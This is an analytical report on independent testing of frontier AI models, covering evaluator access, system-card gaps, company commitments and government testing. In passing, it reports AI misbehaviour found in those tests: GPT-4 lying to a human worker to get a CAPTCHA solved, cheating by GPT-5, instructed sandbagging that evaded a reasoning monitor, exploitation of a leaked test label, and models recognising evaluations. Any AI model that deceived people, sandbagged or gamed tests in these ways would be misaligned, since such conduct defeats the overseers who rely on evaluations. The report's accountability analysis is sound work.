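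Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a prospectus for its forthcoming share sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As Zinner quotes the filing, the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covered one model, while the filing covered where the company's research was heading.

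Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A developer that waits for proof will usually act late. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is the hardest kind of evidence for an outsider to check. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models, the acceleration it expects from them or the timing. A company selling shares may also benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up, although securities law gives it a strong reason not to mislead them.

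The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. The current policy calls for work that Anthropic plans to do anyway: recording all critical AI development, using AI to search the records for threats from people and models, and pursuing ambitious security research. Anthropic also planned to make its internal red teams better at defeating its safeguards than all participants in its public reward programmes combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved a version of this goal for its biological-weapons filters in October, a month before it announced that it had met the threshold.

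The industry-wide list is much more demanding. It includes a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to meeting that standard on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first version of the prospectus, from October, as showing that the company would not slow down by itself and that its business plan depended on AI improving AI. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but the policy would require a delay only if the company had clear evidence that it led every competitor, or strong evidence that its competitors had contained the risk. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

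## Outside testers: access, independence and limits

Under the safety frameworks, the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders can check each of these steps only as far as the developer allows.

### The test of GPT-4 in early 2023

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center's testing team, then called ARC Evals and now METR. The team wanted to know whether the model could keep itself running on the internet without human help, which would require it to earn money, obtain computing power, copy itself and adapt when something went wrong.

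ARC Evals could send requests to early versions of the model, but it could not train them further and never had the version OpenAI released. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. In the most publicized episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

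OpenAI's GPT-4 system card reported that the tested versions were ineffective at replicating on their own. It added that a reliable judgment of the released model would require ARC Evals to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training for the task). OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC Evals had done either.

Months later, ARC Evals published a fuller study using 12 tasks, in which the launch version completed three more tasks than the early one. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though ARC Evals thought better prompts and supporting software could have made them more capable. It thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get close to full replication without fine-tuning, but it did not say the same of the next generation of models.

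*Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* used a new agent to reproduce results on ARC Evals’ tasks, which ranged from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. Other people could check this work because the tests needed little more than ordinary access to the model. Few others can repeat a tester's work when it relies on privileged access.

### What outsiders can be asked to do

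ARC Evals ran an independent capability test, using its own tasks and scoring. A developer cannot easily train a model to pass a test it has not seen, or stop testing when it likes the score. Hired red-teamers instead supply ideas that the developer's staff lack. In the hospital example, a specialist in medical equipment might ask the model about getting into the network through an old scanner, a route nobody at the company would have thought of. The company usually decides which red-teamers to hire, what they should look for and how much of their findings to publish.

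An outsider can also review the developer's own evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small, and its answer options too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

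A capability test would not have exposed the miscounted answer, and a review of Anthropic's argument could not have supplied the missing evidence. METR also wrote an updated review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but told readers to rely on the original. This was sensible, because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes before the public learned of them.

An audit checks whether the company did what its policy requires, so the auditor needs records more than hacking skill. For example, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late under its first policy. An auditor could have found this from the dates alone, but the public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it. Companies have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and some laws now require audits.

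### What each level of access can reveal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, meaning ordinary queries, from grey-box and white-box access to a model's internals. It adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, logs, source code, company documents and "helpful-only" models, which are trained to assist with any request. Developers decide what each tester gets, and often allow only black-box access.

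| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Harmful answers and weak safeguards | Skills hidden behind refusals |
| A version without safeguards | How well the model performs a dangerous task | Deliberate underperformance |
| The model's written reasoning | Cheating, sandbagging or recognition of a test | Reasoning the model does not write down |
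| The parameters, or the ability to retrain the model | Abilities that further training brings out, and internal activity | How the company uses the model |
| Records and interviews with staff | Broken promises, internal use and trends in research | Whatever the records omit and staff do not mention |

Suppose an evaluator with a customer account asks the model to break into a hospital's network and the model refuses. The evaluator learns how the model responds to this wording, but not whether it could carry out the attack. A version without safeguards might try the attack and fail halfway. Its written reasoning could then show whether it missed the flaw in the network or found it and chose not to use it. If evaluators can retrain the model on similar attacks, they may find that a little training is enough for it to succeed. But they would need logs or interviews to learn whether employees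 were already using the model with its filters off.

Access to GPT-5's reasoning helped METR test the model in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers gave METR information it could not have got from the model, but it still had to trust OpenAI to answer accurately.

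*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, even for ordinary queries, providers with overloaded servers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model without telling the tester. They may also update the model during the test, which invalidates the earlier results, or severely limit how many requests a tester can send. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 failed attempts, so a tester limited to 20 attempts a day would need 15 days for a single task.

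*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving testers more access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability and gives governments and customers more reason to trust the result. It acknowledges that this also means extra work for the developer's staff and a small chance that testers leak proprietary information. The paper proposes defined access levels because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

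### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic involved much deeper access than the GPT-4 test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

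The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depended heavily on METR's choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's overall estimate was about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

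METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Benchmark scores cannot separate AI's contribution from that of extra researchers or chips, because all three would raise the scores. METR therefore needed the internal data and interviews, and it still called the estimate substantially uncertain.

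Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post and redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said the confidential details it withheld might help rival developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion, and readers cannot tell how different.

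The access still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

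### Employee-like access, in two versions

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR now had "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports but can require redactions in "narrow" categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

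These terms seem narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information" that METR described three weeks later. This may be because METR began its acceleration study in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. The next assessment should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the more limited programme OpenAI announced on 16 November. Staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models and training processes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the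 company's internal messaging system.

Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed a further restriction. If the assessors are contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern might well keep quiet under that rule, because OpenAI could learn who raised it. Von Arx also pointed out that staff help evaluators find blind spots, which is difficult if the company chooses which staff they talk to.

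OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing safety claims. This selection may be enough to check those claims, but it makes it harder to discover a problem that OpenAI has not thought to include.

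### Who pays, who chooses and who can delay a release

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes mostly from foundations and other donors, with some from UK AISI and a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies. This access is worth more than the money it saves, because an evaluator that offended a developer could still buy ordinary access but could not buy access to an unreleased model.

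Some critics have concerns besides money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no power that the company cannot take away. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

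Others suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider AI a possible cause of human extinction. Evaluators with that background might be inclined to exaggerate dangers that evaluators with friends at the company might excuse.

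METR's record suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. It called the February evidence inadequate, and in November it said that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company had said it had not reached. But METR still has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic chose it and can choose someone else next time. METR staff admitted in 2025 that their review practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

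Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Consulting firms like Accenture earn money by helping businesses adopt AI, a commercial interest that a non-profit does not have. However, a very strict rule on personal and professional ties would exclude many of the people who understand these models best. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. At a minimum, companies can name their testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without identifying who did them, so readers cannot judge the testers' competence or independence.

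Companies have also controlled what testers publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's public report on GPT-5 before publication. Sato, a METR employee, listed the resulting cuts, which included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That defence is fair as long as nobody treats the report as formal oversight.

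METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later. That left little time to fix a serious problem and test again. METR has had longer when its work was not tied to a launch. It spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning.

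None of these arrangements lets the evaluator delay a release. The evaluator can only persuade the company or embarrass it in public, which may sometimes work. Five days after METR published its doubts, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, though the company did not attribute the decision to METR. A developer could make a stronger commitment and still keep the release decision, for example by promising to publish the evaluator's findings a fixed number of days before launch.

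### Security, trade secrets and dangerous information

Developers have good reasons for some restrictions, because every organisation that holds sensitive material is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

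Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Transcripts from a biological red team, for instance, might contain instructions that attackers could use. Anthropic's reason for redacting the acceleration study is harder to assess. If Anthropic has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the risk that METR was studying. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much the redaction was motivated by safety and how much by profit.

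These arguments justify limits on publication more than limits on access. An evaluator can read a secret document on the company's laptop, under a confidentiality agreement, without keeping a copy. The model's parameters can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator tests the model. Security is therefore a weak reason to keep a trusted evaluator from talking to employees, although a company may reasonably limit how many organisations get such access and how much staff time they use.

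### When there is no settled method to check against

Better access helps little without agreement on how to measure risk. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Under the radar?*, a study of AI evaluations based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts. It found that evaluations were useful but could not show on their own that a model was safe, partly because developers could game them and laboratory results did not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Some interviewees also described pressure inside companies to release models quickly.

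Deeper access has made it easier to see inside the companies, but has done less for the science of assessing risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it, but companies rarely make structured claims about the risk of losing control of an AI system. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

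The objection applies less to audits of whether a company followed its own policy. An outsider can check whether the promised security was in place before training began, even if nobody can say how much that security reduced the risk of catastrophe. But a company could satisfy an auditor on many such points and still release a dangerous model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

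Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence, because the field cannot develop standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can inspect. METR's access at Anthropic allowed it to make a better-informed estimate than any outsider had before, but the main weakness of its work there is that other researchers cannot use the redacted evidence to find mistakes or improve the method.

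## What developers publish and whether they kept their commitments

Most people who want to check a developer's safety claims have only the system card, because they cannot interview its staff or read its records. A small omission in the card can change what a result seems to mean.

OpenAI's system card for o3, released in April 2025, reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the tie resulted from how OpenAI ran the test. The models had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, later recommended a much harder format that requires selecting every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably could no longer distinguish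 between strong models, so readers of the card would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader first needs to know which version of the model the developer tested. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company offers in two forms with different safeguards. Refusals can lower the score of the more restricted form.

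The reader also needs to know what the tasks were (ideally with a sample question), how much effort testers put into elicitation, how people scored on the same tasks, the number of runs, and the margin of error. Finally, the developer has to explain how it got from the scores to its decision, and what result would have changed that decision.

### GPT-6 Astra's biology results

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It concluded that Astra was not "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. Four tests supported each judgement.

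| What a reader needs | What OpenAI gives | Missing from the written account of the biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Scores for Astra and, for most Critical tests, for a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse | Which checkpoint produced Astra's scores |
| Tasks | Source, format and scoring of each test | A full sample question |
| Elicitation | Tools supplied in some tests, and a general statement that OpenAI tried several methods | Prompts used and hours spent |
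| Baselines | Expert scores for all four High tests | How long the experts had |
| Runs and uncertainty | Number of questions in each High test | Number of runs and margins of error |
| Reasoning | A threshold for each test and the resulting classification | How many thresholds a model must pass to change level |

The gaps matter little for the High level, because Astra passed three of the four thresholds and OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards. On the fourth, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 45% after an adjustment for refusals, below the threshold of 54%. The test had only 108 questions, so the margin of error could be as much as nine points, and even that result might be a pass.

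Astra's scores depend partly on how evaluators count refusals. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra got 63% right, well short of the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. On the virology test, its raw score was 56% and its adjusted score 63%. SecureBio, which excluded refused questions and tested a pre-release version, got 58%. All three virology scores are far above the 31% threshold, but someone comparing Astra with an older model could easily mix them up.

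The judgement that Astra is not Critical is harder to check, because it depends on the model having tried and failed. In one test, Astra had to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. It scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and fell short of the 0.6 threshold. OpenAI called that threshold preliminary and said the others were difficult to set. In another test reported in the card, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra did this of its own accord, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, but they cannot rule out that it would deliberately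 underperform without being told to.

OpenAI describes elicitation much more fully for a hacking test that Astra passed. The model had web access, up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and 29 hours to break into a browser. Experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. These details are useful, but readers need them more for tests that a model fails.

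The card also discloses faulty tests. OpenAI warns that a perfect score on one hacking benchmark may be inflated, because in one task Astra used a different vulnerability that it remembered. In a biology test that OpenAI is retiring, early versions of the model used a label left in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. A change log lists later corrections, including to health scores that OpenAI first published from a misconfigured test.

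### Two proposals for better reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover everything on the list above and add questions that developers rarely answer in public, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation.

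STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a weak test can score highly if the description is complete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal for organising test records, calls the misuse of such scores "safetywashing".

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on the STREAM standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which came out before the standard, because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but the best account of any single test met only 11 criteria in each of the o3 and Opus 4 reports and five in the Gemini report.

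The gaps differed from company to company. Google, unlike the other two, gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Google's chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made the same results look much less striking.

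None of the three reports contained a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have refuted the developer's conclusion.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommended publishing one question from each benchmark, with any hazardous details removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members of the Forum, an industry body, but all three published their reports within the next four months without a sample question.

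The Forum divides information from biological tests into three tiers. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers also get detailed threat models and methods. The developer shares a model's specific weaknesses, its training data and private question sets only with the few others who need them, such as national security agencies.

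The main disagreement was over elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but others feared that this would help people misuse models, so the Forum put the details in the restricted tier. It suggested that developers could still publish how many hours they had spent on elicitation. That figure would be of almost no use to an attacker, and it would help readers judge a claim like OpenAI's that Astra is not Critical. Some experts also argued that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks an ability, and less when the model has crossed a threshold.

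### Why developers withhold results

Publishing some details would help attackers. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. In biology, even a report without instructions can draw attention to a promising method. Published test questions can also leak into training data.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers address this by giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body in their reports. This largely answers the worry about dangerous information, because a biologist at the institute can confirm that a threat model is realistic without anyone publishing it.

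The statement only partly answers the worry about trust, because it is only as reliable as the checking behind it. OpenAI's card handles this well in one place, where it includes UK AISI's findings on how easily Astra could evade monitoring, along with the institute's caveats that it had limited time and could not finish some of its tests. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that it showed its three detailed biological attack scenarios to "select trusted third parties", but it does not name the reviewers there or report what they thought.

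Outside testers can also publish their own findings, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio reported that a version of that OpenAI model without refusals found a way past certain systems for screening DNA orders. However, confidential sharing does little for researchers outside the arrangement.

Safety concerns do not explain every omission. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises what Anthropic reported about the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of one set of behaviour tests, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity suggested that the model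 had recognised a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Publishing an estimate of this effect seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The paper split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs external red teaming or has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised.

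Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements. The whole team then settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, some of which were as broad as "protecting children".

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. That average is somewhat inflated by the category where companies did best, labelling AI-generated images and audio (92%), because many companies that made no such models earned those points automatically.

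The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the parameters) from theft. The paper reports an average of 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the text among 11 companies with zero. The average score was 34% for programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws and 35% for red teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every risk the White House listed.

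The results on public reporting are the most relevant to system cards. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have kept it without publishing proof. This possibility matters most for weight security, because describing defences in detail can weaken them. It does not apply to promises of public reporting, because a confidential report does not inform the public.

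The method can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta received the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company could also earn points for describing a practice that no outsider had checked.

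### Late, short and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, free for anyone to use, without publishing any safety results. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, says Google explained this by calling the release "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the lack of a model card, which would include such results, appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google later published a six-page card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its promises was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version.

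In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The company told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders including UK AISI had tested the model. The outside testing may well have happened, but the complaint was about publication. The White House commitments called for a report on every significant public release, and a model that Google promoted as its most capable and gave to anyone who wanted it seems to qualify.

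Other companies have released models with no report. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) found no published safety testing, and the company did not answer questions about whether a card existed. xAI had never joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones, which also called for openness about risk assessments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

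OpenAI's "Pro" models are a less obvious case. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a card only for Thinking. Parv, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, found the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro the previous December. GPT-5.2 Pro did markedly better than expected on a biology benchmark, and there was no card to check the result against. OpenAI may have tested both Pro models privately, but a card for a weaker version cannot show that a stronger one stays below a threshold.

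Most of these explanations depend on what counts as a new frontier model or a real release, which the 2023 documents left unclear. A company can avoid publishing a report by calling a model experimental or treating it as a variant of one that already has a card.

Published reports also vary a good deal. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Meta reported testing for chemical, biological and similar threats but gave no numerical results. Developers disclose even less about agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which only four agents had their own system cards. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

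Chinese developers are harder to judge because none of them signed the White House commitments and Reed and colleagues examined only American companies' reports. One of them, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. The risk assessment by Shanghai AI Lab, described earlier, shows that detailed public testing happens in China too, but it is a research institute's study of many models, and readers cannot learn from it what each developer checked before release.

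### Did the guidelines change anything?

The leading American companies now usually publish system cards, arrange outside testing and run biological benchmarks, at least for their main models. They don't usually report on every version, fully describe how they elicited a model's capabilities, or publish evidence that its weights are secure. Companies have mostly adopted the practices that let them control the timing and detail of disclosure.

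The guidelines may have had little effect on what developers publish. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card four months before the White House announced its commitments, so system cards already existed. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other signatories, but Forum members are also the large companies that build frontier models, with more money for safety work and more reason to publish it. The study has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that did not sign. The Forum's advice on sample questions is a small but direct test of influence, and in spring 2025 three of its own members did not follow it.

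The promises gave outsiders written commitments to hold companies to. Journalists and lawmakers could cite a text Google had agreed to, and Google felt obliged to argue that it had complied. It is unclear whether the pressure led Google to publish the Gemini model card sooner, since it may have planned to publish it then anyway.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic keeps a public page matching its commitments to its actions, which addresses the first question but not the second. The White House did not ask companies to report either in 2023. Some jurisdictions now require developers to publish safety information, which will make it even harder to tell what the voluntary commitments achieved.

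## Government testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

A government institute can run some tests better than a company can, because its staff can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and real attacks. OpenAI has made the same argument, citing the government's intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing. But the American and British institutes see unreleased models only because developers have agreed to show them, and neither can stop a release. The American government did hold back two companies' models in June 2026, but it relied on other powers and on pressure.

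### From agreement to feedback

The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

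A test begins with an agreement on access, which can cover testing before and after release. The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Testers also need the ordinary version if they want to know how well its filters work.

Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. An official who tracks attacks on hospitals might recognise that a model had produced a technique known only to a few governments, while the company's own testers could easily have scored the same answer as an ordinary success.

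The institute then tells the developer what it found. The developer can strengthen a filter, retrain the model, delay the launch or do nothing. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and the agreements give CAISI no veto.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the agreements of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and red-teaming results to the government. A developer that reported an alarming result could still release the model.

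In August 2024 the new institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting duty, but the agreements survived because they depended on the companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift since then from AI safety, including work such as giving models human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks.

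Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then changed the administration's approach. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the administration's AI policy. More of the leading developers had now agreed to government testing than under Biden, although none was legally required to take part.

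### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The director must consult several White House advisers and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, but the section does not require the director to consult CAISI on individual models. Critics object to giving this decision to an intelligence agency.

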